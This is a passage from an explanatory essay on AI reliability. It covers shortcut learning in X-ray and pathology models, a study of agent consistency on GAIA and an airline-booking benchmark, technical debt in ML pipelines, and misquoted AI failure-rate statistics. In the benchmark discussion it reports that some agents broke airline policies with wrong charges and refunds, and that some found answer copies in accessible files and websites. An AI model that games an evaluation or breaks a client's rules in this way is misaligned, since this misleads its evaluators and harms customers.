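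The X-ray study has weaknesses. Only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia, so the true value of the 0.815 score could plausibly be from 0.745 to 0.885. The hospitals' labels also differed, since Mount Sinai's counted pneumonia that a radiologist had mentioned only as a possibility. And models trained at a single hospital did about as well in Indiana as at that hospital.

Training and testing at one hospital doesn't rule out shortcuts either. Within Mount Sinai, a model could distinguish X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy. The departments used portable scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were stored with black and white reversed, which the researchers noticed only when they went through the images by hand. Ward patients had pneumonia more often (41% against 33%), so a model could have used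 differences between the scanners as a shortcut to predict it.

In the points program, a person would have to write in a shortcut like this. A doctor might choose a poor rule, but no doctor would add two points for a metal token in the corner of an X-ray, and a colleague reading the rules would notice if one did.

### Shortcuts in newer medical models

Newer models that analyse tissue slides still encode which hospital a slide came from. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) tested ten of them. Hospitals stain their slides differently, and the hospital was easier to predict from every model's internal data than the type of cancer was. When classifiers built on these models misidentified a cancer, they tended to confuse the slide with others from the same hospital. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) cites a later comparison of 20 such models. None was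 fully robust to a change of hospital, although models with more training data tended to do better.

Developers can use further training to reduce a model's reliance on a known shortcut. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports that an extra round of training made every tissue model in the study less sensitive to which hospital an image came from, with almost no change in average accuracy. *RoentMod* addresses a shortcut in some chest X-ray models, which were using signs of one disease as a clue to another. The researchers generated realistic X-rays with a chosen disease added, and training on these removed the shortcut. Both methods require someone to identify the misleading cue first.

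A recent experiment also complicates the findings from 2018. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained two models on NIH X-rays and tested them at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. The models still ranked patients well. One model's average AUC fell from 0.857 to 0.824 at Stanford, but in Hanoi it rose from 0.829 to 0.893, perhaps because the Hanoi labels were more accurate.

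The NIH alarm thresholds worked poorly at Stanford. A model outputs a score, and the developers choose how high it must be to raise an alarm. With the NIH thresholds, the same model caught 42% of oedema cases (fluid in the lungs) at NIH but under 1% at Stanford (one image out of 121). It still ranked Stanford's oedema cases well above most other images, but nearly all of their scores fell below the threshold. Stanford could fix this by choosing its own threshold if it had enough local X-rays with known answers.

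Chapagai and colleagues also tested a popular safeguard, a heat map of the parts of the image that most influenced the model, which is meant to help doctors spot and ignore results based on the wrong area. How closely the map concentrated on the chest barely indicated whether an alarm was right, and for one model the relationship reversed between hospitals. The model's own score was a better guide. In Hanoi, keeping only the half of that model's alarms with the strongest scores cut the share of false ones from 57% to 42%.

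### Running an agent five times

Developers may see an agent behave differently just by running the same copy again, whereas with an image classifier they have to train several copies. Rabanser and colleagues, whose consistency formula came up earlier, tested agents built on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used two benchmarks, which are public sets of tasks for comparing AI systems. GAIA has 165 questions that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning to answer. τ-bench simulates airline customer service. The agent talks to a simulated customer, has to follow the airline's policies, and succeeds if the bookings database ends up in the right state.

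Each agent attempted every task five times. Language models normally pick each next piece of text partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. Rabanser and colleagues set it to zero where they could, which removes the deliberate randomness. Runs could still differ because of the rounding and batching effects described earlier, and because of the order in which the chips schedule their calculations. Users cannot set the temperature of the models that reason at length before answering, so those runs may include deliberate randomness too. For agents on the live web, pages can also change between runs. The results therefore show how much a user would see an agent vary, but not how much each cause contributes.

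Even simple question-and-answer tests need repeated runs. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) ran nine models 20 times each on sets of mathematics problems, changing only the seed used during the test. The scores had standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points. They varied most on sets of 30 and 40 questions, where one more correct answer raises the score by about three points.

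Rabanser and colleagues then varied the conditions in three ways:

- They had a language model reword the instructions five times, with typos and abbreviations like those of real users.
- They made tool calls fail at random, for example by timing out, with a 20% chance for each call.
- They changed the format of the data, so that "flight_number" became "flightNumber" and 14:00 became 2:00 PM.

Some of these tests may be easier than they appear. In one published example, the original question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, but the reworded version names Paris, which makes the task easier. The tool failures may also have been mild. In the published pseudocode, the testing software retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of success. Only about one fault in ten would remain after all three retries (0.7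 × 0.5 × 0.3), so the agent would see a failure on about 2% of its calls.

### Two agents that are right 90% of the time

Rabanser and colleagues divide reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Their main measure of consistency averages (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks, where *p* is the share of runs in which the agent completes a given task. Suppose agent A always completes the same nine tasks out of ten and always fails the tenth, while agent B completes each task in 90% of its runs. Both have an average success rate of 90%.

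Agent A scores 1 because *p* is 1 on nine tasks and 0 on the other, and (2*p* − 1)² equals 1 in both cases. Agent B scores (1.8 − 1)² = 0.64 because its *p* is always 0.9. If each task is run five times, agent A passes all five runs on 90% of the tasks, while agent B does so on only about 59% (0.9⁵). If one success in five attempts is enough, agent A still passes 90% of the tasks, but agent B passes nearly all of them. Agent B is therefore better for a demonstration in which someone can try again, but worse for a clinic that gets one attempt at each patient's booking.

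Five runs is a small sample, and it slightly raises the score of an inconsistent agent. An agent that completes every task exactly half the time should score 0, but five runs can split no more evenly than three to two, so over many tasks it would average 0.2. The same calculation gives agent B an average of about 0.71 instead of 0.64.

A more serious problem with the preprint was its original formula, which gave a score of 0 to any task with mixed results, according to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's public results page. An agent that succeeded four times out of five got the same score as one that succeeded half the time. Under the corrected formula, the first agent gets 0.36.

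Robustness is the agent's success rate under changed conditions divided by its normal success rate, capped at 1.

Predictability measures how useful an agent's stated confidence is. After each task, the researchers asked the agent how sure it was, from 0 to 100. Calibration measures whether confidence matches the actual success rate, so that tasks with 80% confidence succeed 80% of the time. Discrimination measures whether the agent is more confident on the tasks it gets right than on the ones it gets wrong. An agent that succeeds on 70% of tasks and always says "70%" is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help users decide which results to check. The overall predictability score covers both calibration and discrimination, and is 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and outcome. This agent would score 0.79, while one with the same success rate that said 95% when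 right and 30% when wrong would score 0.97.

Safety here means only how often the agent breaks a rule and how bad the consequences are when it does. The rules include checking a customer's identity and refunding the correct amount. Another language model, GPT-4o, reads the record of each run to identify violations and judge their severity. The overall reliability score excludes safety because an average could hide a rare disaster.

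### What improved and what didn't

Agents have become much more accurate over the two years, while overall reliability has improved only a little. The gains were moderate on the airline tasks and barely visible on GAIA, where Princeton reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than the models they replaced. The tracker's leaderboard shows how widely the 15 agents differ:

| Measure | Lowest | Highest |
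|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 17% | 80% |
| Consistency of outcome | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| Consistency in types of action | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Consistency in order of actions | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Consistency of cost and time | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Robustness to tool failures | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Robustness to changed formats | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Robustness to rewording | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Calibration | 0.36 | 0.93 |
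| Discrimination (0.5 is chance) | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| Share of tasks with no rule broken | 0.67 | 0.99 |

Consistency has improved little. Agents tended to choose the same types of action each time but in a different order, which makes their work harder to audit. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because a larger model can approach a task in more ways. The agent with the lowest success rate, 17%, scored 0.80 for consistency of outcome because it failed most tasks every time. High consistency is therefore desirable only when the success rate is also high.

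Most agents coped well with tool failures and changed formats, subject to the caveat about retries. Rewording caused more trouble, especially on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a slight misreading does limited damage on the airline tasks because they allow only a few valid actions, whereas on GAIA it can lead the agent to a completely different web search.

Calibration has clearly improved, most of all in Anthropic's Claude models, but nearly all the agents were still badly overconfident on the airline tasks. Discrimination improved somewhat on those tasks but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse at it than older ones. The newer agents are thus better at estimating how often they succeed overall than at identifying the tasks they have failed. A clinic that wants to know which bookings to check needs the second ability.

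The latest models also broke the airline's rules much less often than earlier ones. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model. Rabanser and colleagues describe most violations as low to moderate in severity, although on the leaderboard the average severity for nine of the 15 agents is slightly worse than "medium" on the tasks where they broke a rule.

A conventional booking program would do better on some of these measures and worse on others. Given the same input and database, it would normally do the same thing every time, so it would score 1 for consistency of outcome even if it were wrong. US aviation regulators require this kind of repeatability from flight-critical software. But if somebody renamed "flight_number" to "flightNumber", an ordinary program that looks for the old name would probably stop working until a programmer fixed it, whereas this kind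 of change barely affected most of the agents. A typical booking form also couldn't make sense of a request full of typos. Agents accept a much wider range of inputs, which is an advantage in operation but also part of why nobody can test every input.

### Would a capable enough agent be reliable anyway?

One objection is that reliability does not need separate attention because it should improve if models keep getting more capable. An agent that always succeeds is consistent, and it can correctly report 100% confidence every time.

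The study's data partly support this. The six most accurate agents on the leaderboard are also the six most reliable. The consistency formula makes some link unavoidable, since an agent with an average success rate of *a* can't have a consistency score below (2*a* − 1)². That minimum is 0 at a 50% success rate, 0.64 at 90% and 0.96 at 99%.

Rabanser and colleagues accept that how agents fail would not matter if they were perfectly accurate, but note that agents are far from it and that researchers keep writing harder benchmarks. Agents with equal accuracy can fail in different ways. Two agents on the leaderboard each succeed about half the time, but one scores 0.55 for consistency of outcome and the other 0.67. If an agent always fails on the same kind of task, its developers can find out why.

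In *New Paper*, a blog post about the preprint, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan consider a harder version of the objection, that 99% accuracy might be good enough even if the remaining 1% were unpredictable. They disagree for agents that work alone where mistakes have serious consequences, and estimate that such agents would need between 99.9% and 99.999% accuracy before reliability stopped being a separate concern. An agent that changed 200 appointments a day with 99% accuracy would get about two wrong every day, and the clinic would have to check all 200 to find them. If a person already reviews everything the agent does, much lower reliability may be acceptable.

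They also concede that reliability, though improving more slowly than accuracy, is not necessarily improving slowly. A straight line through their preprint results would reach perfect reliability in about three years. They doubt progress will stay linear, because they expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. That is a guess, and two years of data cannot settle it. In late November 2026, the tracker still had no model newer than that spring, so it does not cover the more capable models released since.

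The objection seems right about the long run but much weaker as advice to someone deciding now whether to let an agent work unsupervised, because the average success rate leaves out too much of what they need to know.

### Mistakes in the tests themselves

The study covers only two benchmarks and uses one scaffold for each, the code that gives a model its instructions and tools. A different scaffold might change the results considerably. GPT-4o, the language model that judged the rule-breaking, can also make mistakes.

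The test data also had errors. Other researchers found that 24 of the airline benchmark's original 50 tasks had wrong answers in the key or ambiguous instructions, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. Accuracy was considerably higher on these than on the full set, and calibration improved the most among the reliability measures. That makes sense, because an agent that solves a task and reports high confidence looks overconfident if a faulty key marks it wrong. Consistency and robustness did not reliably improve, so the faulty tasks do not explain the weak results on those measures.

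Removing them also leaves a test of just 26 tasks. By the reasoning behind the 3/*n* rule, an agent that passed them all would have shown only that it probably fails on fewer than about one in nine tasks of that kind.

GAIA had the opposite fault, because agents could find the answers. The Princeton researchers report that the correct answer to each question was in a file the agent could open, and that agents often went straight to websites with copies of the answers. The researchers closed these loopholes for the final version. They also found that the agent had been failing every task with a spreadsheet because the scaffold lacked the software to open one. An agent that failed those tasks on every run would have got a perfect consistency score for them.

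## Engineers' reports: data dependence and maintenance

The missing spreadsheet software was a fault in the ordinary code around a model. Engineers who run AI systems write a great deal about such code and the data that flows through it. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015) drew on their experience at Google to argue that a learned model is fairly quick and cheap to build but expensive to maintain.

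Sculley and colleagues describe the burden of maintaining AI systems as technical debt, a metaphor that the programmer Ward Cunningham introduced in 1992. A team that takes a shortcut to release its software sooner has to do extra work on later changes, like interest on a loan, until someone fixes the shortcut. They argue that AI systems have all the kinds of debt found in conventional software plus some of their own, which are harder to see because they lie in how the parts of a system affect each other.

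### The model is a small part of the system

Sculley and colleagues estimate that machine-learning code might make up at most 5% of the code in a mature system. Fitting the ward model could take a few dozen lines that call a standard package. The hospital also needs code to fetch blood results, convert pounds to kilograms, match each reading to the right patient and page the nurse. Much of the remainder is "glue code", which moves data into and out of general-purpose packages. It tends to tie the system to one package, so even trying another takes a lot of work.

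An AI system's settings can take up more lines than its code. One input may have wrong values for four days in September, another may not exist before October, and a third may be unavailable in live use, so the system needs a substitute. Engineers have to record each exception in the settings, and a mistake there can spoil a model without stopping the program.

The 5% figure is a rough estimate from experience, and having a small learned part doesn't by itself make an AI system harder to maintain. If anything, it makes maintenance easier, because engineers can specify and test the other 95% like any other software. The argument that AI systems are harder to maintain depends on how the learned part affects everything connected to it.

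### Changing one input changes the rest

Sculley and colleagues call the main effect entanglement and sum it up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". Suppose the ward model relies about equally on pulse and breathing rate, which usually rise together. The hospital then buys cheaper pulse sensors that give noisier readings. When the data scientists refit the model, it relies less on pulse and more on breathing rate and perhaps age. A patient whose pulse reading was accurate now gets a different prediction. Adding an input, removing one or changing a training setting can have the same effect.

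In the points program, raising the score for a fast pulse from two points to three adds one point to the total of each patient with a fast pulse and changes nobody else's. But the program still has some entanglement, because doctors chose five points as the alarm level when a fast pulse was worth two, and they would have to reconsider that level.

One remedy is to build several separate models and combine their answers, but this can create a new entanglement, in which improving one model makes the combined answers worse. Suppose three models vote on ten patients. Model A is wrong about patients 1, 2 and 3, model B about 4 and 5, and model C about 6 and 7, so the majority is right every time. The developers then improve model A, which is now wrong only about patients 4 and 6. The majority is now wrong about both, because model B is also wrong about patient 4 and model C about patient 6.

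A similar problem arises when a team builds one model on top of another. If the hospital wants predictions for teenagers, a quick solution is to add a small second model that corrects the adult model's output. Any later improvement to the adult model may make those corrections wrong. With several layers of corrections, a team can reach a point where improving any single model makes the whole system worse.

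### Inputs and outputs that other people control

Most of the ward model's inputs come from systems that other departments own and can change at any time. Sculley and colleagues call these unstable data dependencies, and warn that even an improvement to an input can do harm. Suppose the laboratory's potassium readings have been 10% too high for years. The model has learned from those readings, so its predictions already allow for the error. When the laboratory fixes its machine, the predictions get worse. The points program would probably get better, because doctors set its potassium limit using medical knowledge, not the faulty machine's readings.

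A team can protect itself by keeping a frozen copy of an input until it has checked the new version, but the copy gradually goes out of date and the team has two versions to maintain.

Other inputs contribute almost nothing but can still cause a failure. In an example from Sculley and colleagues, a company changes its product numbers and leaves both the old and new numbers in its model to ease the transition. A year later, somebody deletes the code that fills in the old numbers, which the model still uses for some products. Such inputs stay in a model because nobody notices that they have become redundant, or because a team in a hurry added a whole group of inputs when only a few helped. To find them, a team can remove each input in turn, refit the model and see whether the score drops, which takes 80 refits for a model with 80 inputs.

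Standard tools can usually find this kind of dependence in code. If a programmer deletes a function that another part of the program still calls, a tool will often report the broken call before the program runs. In 2015, comparable tools for data were far less common.

People and programs can depend on a model's outputs too, without its developers knowing. Sculley and colleagues call them undeclared consumers. For example, a bed manager might find the ward model's predictions in a log file and start using them to plan staffing. If the data scientists then refit the model and the average predicted risk falls, the manager might schedule one fewer nurse for the night shift. Undeclared consumers can also create feedback loops, in which a model's output affects the data it later learns from. Conventional software has undeclared consumers as well, and the remedy in both cases is to restrict who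 can read the output.

### How a blank field becomes a missed alarm

The most dangerous data faults produce numbers that look normal. Suppose the ward model uses the litres of extra oxygen a patient receives each minute, where zero means the patient is breathing ordinary air.

1. The supplier of the record system redesigns the nurses' form and moves the oxygen field to a second page. Nurses on busy wards stop filling it in, so the system sends a blank.
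2. The model accepts only numbers. Years ago, a programmer set the pipeline (the code that prepares the data) to replace any blank with zero.
3. Zero is a perfectly valid value, so the program reports no error.
4. The model treats a patient on four litres as if they needed no oxygen. If each litre adds 0.3 to the logarithm of the odds, a patient whose risk should be 40% gets a prediction of 17%.
5. The alarm sounds at 30%, so it stays silent. If the patient gets worse, the case looks like one of the misses that everyone expects from an imperfect model.

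The points program would fail in the same way. If it gives two points for extra oxygen, the patient's total falls from six to four, and no one is paged. The rule works as specified, but on a wrong number. In both systems the fault is in the conventional code that turned a blank into a zero, and a programmer could have prevented it by making the pipeline reject blanks.

In *Deequ*, a paper on a data-checking tool from Amazon, Schelter, Grafberger and colleagues note that machine-learning pipelines make many unstated assumptions about their data, and that breaking one can cause either a crash or a wrong prediction. A crash would be much better for the patient, because somebody would notice it. Biessmann, Golebiowski and colleagues, another Amazon team, warn in *Automated Data Validation in Machine Learning Systems* that subtle changes in input can make predictions unfair as well as unreliable.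 Here, patients on the busiest wards would lose the most alarms.

The two programs differ more in how easily staff can find the fault and correct its effects. A nurse using the points program may see "oxygen: 0 points" for a patient wearing an oxygen mask. Once someone finds the fault, the hospital knows that every affected patient's score was exactly two points too low. In a complicated learned model, the effect of oxygen may depend on age, pulse and all the other inputs, so the data scientists would have to recover the true values and run each case again.

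Refitting can also build the fault into the model. If the data scientists refit it on several months of false zeros, the model learns that the oxygen reading is a poor predictor of who gets worse. After somebody repairs the form, the model gives the correct readings too little weight until the next refit. The points program would work normally again as soon as the form was repaired.

### When training and live use compute an input differently

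AI systems often use one piece of code to compute a learned model's inputs from old records for training, and another to compute them from live data. The training code can be slow and flexible, while the live code has to be fast. If the two give different values for the same case, engineers call the mismatch training-serving skew.

The ward model might use a patient's average pulse over the last hour. The training code calculates this average from complete records, including readings that reached the database 40 minutes late. The live code can use only the readings that have arrived so far. Even if neither piece of code has a bug, the model now receives averages based on less complete data than those it was trained on.

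*Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues, 2019) describes a team that used a model to improve how apps collect customer feedback. One of the model's text inputs had capital letters in the training data but only lower-case letters in live use. A model can treat "HeartRate" and "heartrate" as unrelated values, so some of the live values were new to it. The team added a step that converted the training data to lower case, and the model's quality measurably improved.

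Conventional programs can have a related problem, as when a shop's website and its invoicing system calculate a discount differently. But the points program has no training stage, so its live calculation can't differ from one used in training. Skew is probably one of the faults in these reports most specific to learned models.

### Google's 28 tests

*The ML Test Score* (Breck, Cai and colleagues, 2017) presents a checklist of 28 tests, in four groups of seven, based on Google's experience.

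| Group | Examples of what a team should do |
|---|---|
| Data | Write down what each input should look like (an adult is between one and ten feet tall); remove inputs that cost more than they add; test the code that computes inputs |
| Model | Compare the model with a simpler one; score important groups of users separately; measure how fast an old model gets worse |
| Infrastructure | Test the whole pipeline from data to release; try each new model on a small share of users first; practise going back to the previous model |
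| Monitoring | Find out when a data supplier changes something; check for training-serving skew; track the quality of live predictions |

A team gets half a point for running a test by hand and recording the result, and a full point for running it automatically and repeatedly. The final score is the lowest of the four group totals. A team with 6 points for data, 5 for its model, 6 for infrastructure and 1 for monitoring scores 1, which on the published scale means serious holes in reliability are possible. A score above 3 is suitable for a system that an organisation depends on heavily.

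Not all of these tests would catch the oxygen fault. A rule that oxygen must be between 0 and 15 litres would accept the false zeros. A better check would compare each day with the one before and send an alert if, for example, the share of patients on oxygen fell from 12% to 2%. The hospital would have to choose how large a change triggers the alert, and if it set the limit too low, the engineers would get false alarms, as the nurses do. Checking for blanks before the pipeline replaces them would be simpler.

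Breck and colleagues interviewed 36 Google teams about the list. No more than 80% of the teams used any one test, although at least half the teams did most of them in some form. One team discovered during its interview that a thousand-line file that computed its inputs had no tests. Another had no way to notice if its worldwide service started predicting poorly in a single country. Several assumed the larger team that supplied their data would find any problem, although that team might have had different requirements. Skew caused failures in live systems at many teams, but the test for it was among those they ran least.

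The list leaves out ordinary good practices that teams still have to follow, such as testing the rest of the code. This supports the view that a careful AI team has more to check than a careful conventional one. Scores on Google's scale matched the engineers' own impressions of their systems, but the study did not measure whether higher-scoring systems failed less often.

### A public-sector pipeline in Brazil

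Some of these problems have persisted since the early Google systems. *From Pre-labeling to Production* (Ferreira, Rocha et al., 2025) describes a project on Brasil Participativo, a Brazilian federal website where citizens propose policies. In two years the site attracted about 1.6 million users and over 42,000 proposals, far more than officials could read, so they tended to assess only the most popular ones. The team built a model to sort every proposal into one of 36 subjects.

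The model needed examples labelled with the correct subject, but experts had little time to label them. The team instead had a language model, Gemma 3, label 10,186 proposals, which took about 95 minutes. The team measured progress against these labels for around six months before checking them. Three experts then independently labelled a sample of 200. At least two of them agreed on 159 proposals, and the language model had chosen the same subject for only 80 of those. Some of the proposals were ambiguous, since one expert often disagreed with the other two, but experts would still often have rejected the labels the team had been using.

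The data arrived as a plain file, without a version number or any record of where it came from. The team updated it once, in April 2025, while citizens submitted 8,647 new proposals between March and October. The team had to match inputs by hand to compare results from different files, and sometimes it could not reproduce an earlier result. One engineer said that requests for data or tools usually took two to three months, and that first access to the database took six to eight. Developers of a conventional program would have had to wait for the same permissions, but they would not have needed thousands of labelled proposals to write its rules.

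The team also tried splitting the work between two classifiers, one for common subjects and one for rare ones. Tested separately, the classifiers were right 77% and 75% of the time, compared with 68% for a single classifier that handled everything. In simulated live use, the pair was right only 53% of the time, compared with 66% for the single classifier, and took about 50% longer to answer.

The separate tests had given each classifier only the proposals it was meant to handle. In the simulation, every proposal went first to the classifier for common subjects, which was so confident about proposals on rare subjects that it seldom passed them on. Conventional software can also have parts that pass their own tests but fail together. The test labels also came from Gemma, so even the 66% measures how well the classifier matched Gemma's labels, not how often an expert would agree with it.

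### What published cases leave out

This is one team's account of one project, but it resembles many older accounts. *Challenges in Deploying Machine Learning* (Paleyes, Urma and Lawrence, 2022) collects case studies from many industries and reports problems at every stage, from gathering data to updating the finished model. To choose buildings for inspection, Atlanta's fire department had to combine 12 datasets in which the same address was sometimes spelled differently. At Twitter, information about a single user was scattered across many services, and some of it existed only in logs. Airbnb's search team began with a complex neural network, failed several times to put it into operation, and succeeded with a much simpler one.

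These cases predate the spread of large language models, so they are more useful as history than as a guide to what is hard now. One well-documented case is enough to prove that a mechanism exists, but the cases can't show how common each problem was, because teams choose what to publish. Companies may hide embarrassing failures, and engineers have little to write about when a project goes smoothly. Articles for a machine-learning audience are also likely to focus on whatever seems unique to machine learning. It is hard to say which way these effects bias the published record, and Paleyes and colleagues sensibly decline to rank the problems by severity.

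Collecting more papers doesn't solve this. Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues (2026), in *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems*, reviewed 60 studies and listed 31 types of debt, which they linked to 6 safety hazards and 12 security weaknesses. They usefully treat maintenance problems as risks to safety and security, and consider accidents and attacks together. For example, the bed manager's unofficial use of risk predictions is a nuisance for the data scientists, but it also endangers patients if refitting the model leaves a ward short of nurses. An attacker who altered the predictions could cause the same shortage.

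Tukur and colleagues also state that AI debt, unlike conventional debt, often stays hidden. This may be true, but they reviewed studies about AI systems, which can't test a comparison with conventional software. Their list of 31 types of debt also doesn't show that AI systems have more of it, since the list includes documentation and testing problems that any software project can have.

### Counting the shortcuts that programmers admit

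Researchers can also make the comparison using public code, without relying on teams to write up their problems. Programmers often leave comments such as "TODO: fix this properly" beside a shortcut, which researchers call self-admitted technical debt. Selvanayagam, Ghaleb and Abdellatif (2026), in *Self-Admitted Technical Debt in LLM Software*, compared 159 projects built around large language models (LLMs), 159 other machine-learning projects and 159 conventional ones, all open-source and written mainly in Python. They used an automatic classifier to flag comments that seemed to admit a shortcut, and traced when each comment appeared and disappeared.

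| Measure | LLM | Other machine learning | Conventional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of current comments flagged | 3.95% | 4.10% | 3.23% |
| Median days until a project's first flagged comment | 492 | 204 | 1,005 |
| Median days until removal | 553 | 401 | 776 |
| Share of flagged comments removed | 49.1% | 53.9% | 55.8% |
| Share of files with a flagged comment | 45.7% | 53.4% | 50.8% |

Both kinds of AI project had about a quarter more admitted debt than the conventional ones, measured by share of comments. An earlier study had found twice as much in machine-learning projects as in conventional ones. By share of files, however, the LLM projects had the least. In all three groups, programmers removed the first flagged comment in a file less than 5% of the time, so early shortcuts tend to be permanent.

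The difference of a quarter between LLM and conventional projects may not be real either. When the researchers checked 377 of the flagged comments from LLM projects by hand, they found that 44% contained no admission of technical debt. Correcting for this would lower the LLM rate from 3.95% to about 2.2%. They did not check the conventional projects in the same way. If about 31% of the flagged comments there were also wrongly flagged, the two corrected rates would be equal.

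The timings are even less certain. The LLM projects started after November 2022 and the other machine-learning projects between 2015 and 2021, so differences in age could explain much of the pattern. Selvanayagam and colleagues also report that a typical file in an LLM project went 1,144 days before its first flagged comment, slightly longer than any of these projects could have existed when the team collected the data.

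The comments show that some of the extra work comes from relying on other people's software. Of 143 clear examples from LLM projects, 32 fell into three new categories. In 16 of these, programmers were waiting for someone else to update a library, in nine they were working around a missing feature in a model or its tools, and in seven they had put off tuning the code for particular hardware. One comment reads "HACK: No official tokenizer available for Claude 3" (a tokenizer splits text into the pieces that a model processes). Conventional programmers also wait for other people's updates, but model suppliers change their products unusually fast.

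Programmers can only write comments about shortcuts they know they took. They can't flag an oxygen field that went blank after the code was finished, or a prediction that a bed manager started using without telling them. The study therefore misses the hidden dependencies that worried Sculley and colleagues. It mostly measures the kind of debt that AI systems share with conventional software, and the difference between the two in that kind of debt is small at most.

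## Interviews and surveys: what stops projects and how teams cope

Many AI projects end before anyone publishes code or writes a paper about them, so researchers have to learn about them by asking the people involved. The best-known figures on the subject are failure rates. Commentators often repeat that 87% of data science projects never reach operation, that 95% of companies' pilots of generative AI (models that produce text, images or code) fail, and that AI projects fail twice as often as other IT projects. All three claims are much weaker than they sound, and only the last compares AI with anything else.

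### Where the 87% came from

The claim that 87% of data science projects never reach production spread from an article by VentureBeat (2019), a technology news site, about a conference panel with Deborah Leff of IBM and Chris Chapo of the clothing company Gap. The writer asked in passing why only 13% of projects reach production, but gave no source, number of projects or definition of a project. Built In's *Why Nearly 90% of Machine Learning Projects Fail* later cited the article as a report that nearly 90% of machine-learning models never reach production, although the original figure was for data science projects.

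The number may come from a 2017 survey by the firm Rexer Analytics, in which 13% of data scientists said that their models always get deployed. That would be a different claim, because the other 87% would include a data scientist who had deployed nine models out of ten.

Packt's *Avoiding AI failure* tentatively traces a similar claim, that 85% of AI projects fail, to a 2018 prediction by the research firm Gartner. Gartner predicted that 85% of AI projects would "deliver erroneous outcomes" because of bias in the data, the algorithms or the teams. If that is the source, people retold a forecast of wrong results as a count of projects that never delivered.

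The 2019 panel did produce one useful case. Gap's data scientists built a model to work out how many items of each clothing size the company would need, and an engineer rewrote it in another programming language and put it into operation. A count of projects that reach operation would include it as a success, but about four years later the company realised that the model had been broken for three and a half of those years. Chapo said this happened because nobody owned it.

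### What the 95% counted

In *MIT report*, an August 2025 article for *Fortune*, Estrada (2025) wrote that 95% of generative AI pilots at companies were failing. The figure came from *The GenAI Divide*, a report by Challapally, Pease and colleagues (2025) from the NANDA project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They interviewed people from 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four conferences and reviewed over 300 publicly announced projects. They then estimated how many organisations had reached each stage of adoption with general-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT, and with tools built for a specific task.

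| Share of organisations | Investigated | Piloted | Successfully implemented |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose chatbots | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Task-specific tools | 60% | 20% | 5% |

The 95% covers every organisation outside the bottom right-hand cell of the table. As the podcaster Wiblin (2026) points out, that includes the 80% that never ran a pilot of a task-specific tool. Of the organisations that did run one, a quarter succeeded. Of those that piloted a general-purpose chatbot, four in five succeeded.

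Even the quarter is uncertain. Wiblin thinks the 5% comes from the 52 interviews alone, which would make it two or three organisations. If it was three, and the 52 had been a random sample, the true share could plausibly be from about 1% to 16%.

Challapally and colleagues also defined success in an unusual way. They counted a task-specific tool as successful only if users or executives had remarked on a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit. A tool that did its job, broke even and was used by staff every day would not have qualified. Elsewhere in their report, they describe the same 5% as the share that reached production, and write that 95% of organisations are getting no return at all. These three claims are different, and the data fit at most one of them.

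The survey of obstacles is a little more informative. Respondents rated unwillingness to adopt new tools as the most common obstacle, which could hold up any new software, and worries about output quality as the second. Challapally and colleagues nonetheless list model quality among the "myths" about what holds AI back. They conclude that the real problem is tools that do not learn from feedback, and they recommend frameworks for AI agents, including NANDA's own. Wiblin notes that all four researchers were working on such frameworks. They may still be right, but readers of the headline could not have known about their interest in these frameworks, and at first could get the report only by filling in a request form.

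### Twice the failure rate of what?

A 2024 report from RAND, an American research organisation, says that by some estimates more than 80% of AI projects fail, twice the rate for other IT projects. This is the most important claim for comparing AI with conventional software, but RAND was citing other people's research, as ITPro's *Why are so many AI projects destined for failure?* makes clear. RAND itself interviewed 65 AI experts about why projects fail. Such interviews can uncover causes, but they cannot produce a failure rate for AI projects, let alone for other IT projects.

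If 80% is twice the ordinary rate, then about 40% of ordinary IT projects fail, but that figure depends on what counts as failure. *Why Data Science Projects Fail* (2024), from INFORMS, a professional society for analysts, cites a 2020 report by the Standish Group, which has tracked IT projects for decades. In that report, only 19% of IT projects met all their goals for scope, time, budget and quality. By that strict standard 81% failed, about the same as the estimate for AI. None of these sources applies the same definition of failure to both kinds of project, so they don't establish that AI projects fail twice as often.

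A fair count would still be hard to interpret. Learned models tend to be used for harder problems, so more of the attempts will probably fail. Prototypes are also cheap enough that the hospital's data scientists could fit ten models in a year and drop nine without wasting much money. In Packt's *Why AI projects fail*, an interviewee who works for a drug company argues that a project hasn't necessarily failed if its model doesn't reach production, and points out that over 80% of vaccines fail too.

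None of these figures measures how often an AI system harms someone once it is in use. Suppose the hospital ends its pilot after finding that four in five alarms are false. That would count as a failure in all of the statistics, although finding such problems is the purpose of a pilot. If the hospital bought the model anyway, cut the night staff and saved a lot of money, that would count as a success by the NANDA standard, even if the model missed patients who were getting worse. At best, the failure rates are evidence about how much work it takes to get a useful AI system running.

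### Data problems that surface late

Interviews are more useful for understanding how projects go wrong than for estimating how many do. In an influential early study, *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (2021), Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues at Google interviewed 53 AI practitioners in India, the United States and several countries in East and West Africa. All worked in fields where mistakes can be serious, such as health, conservation and lending.

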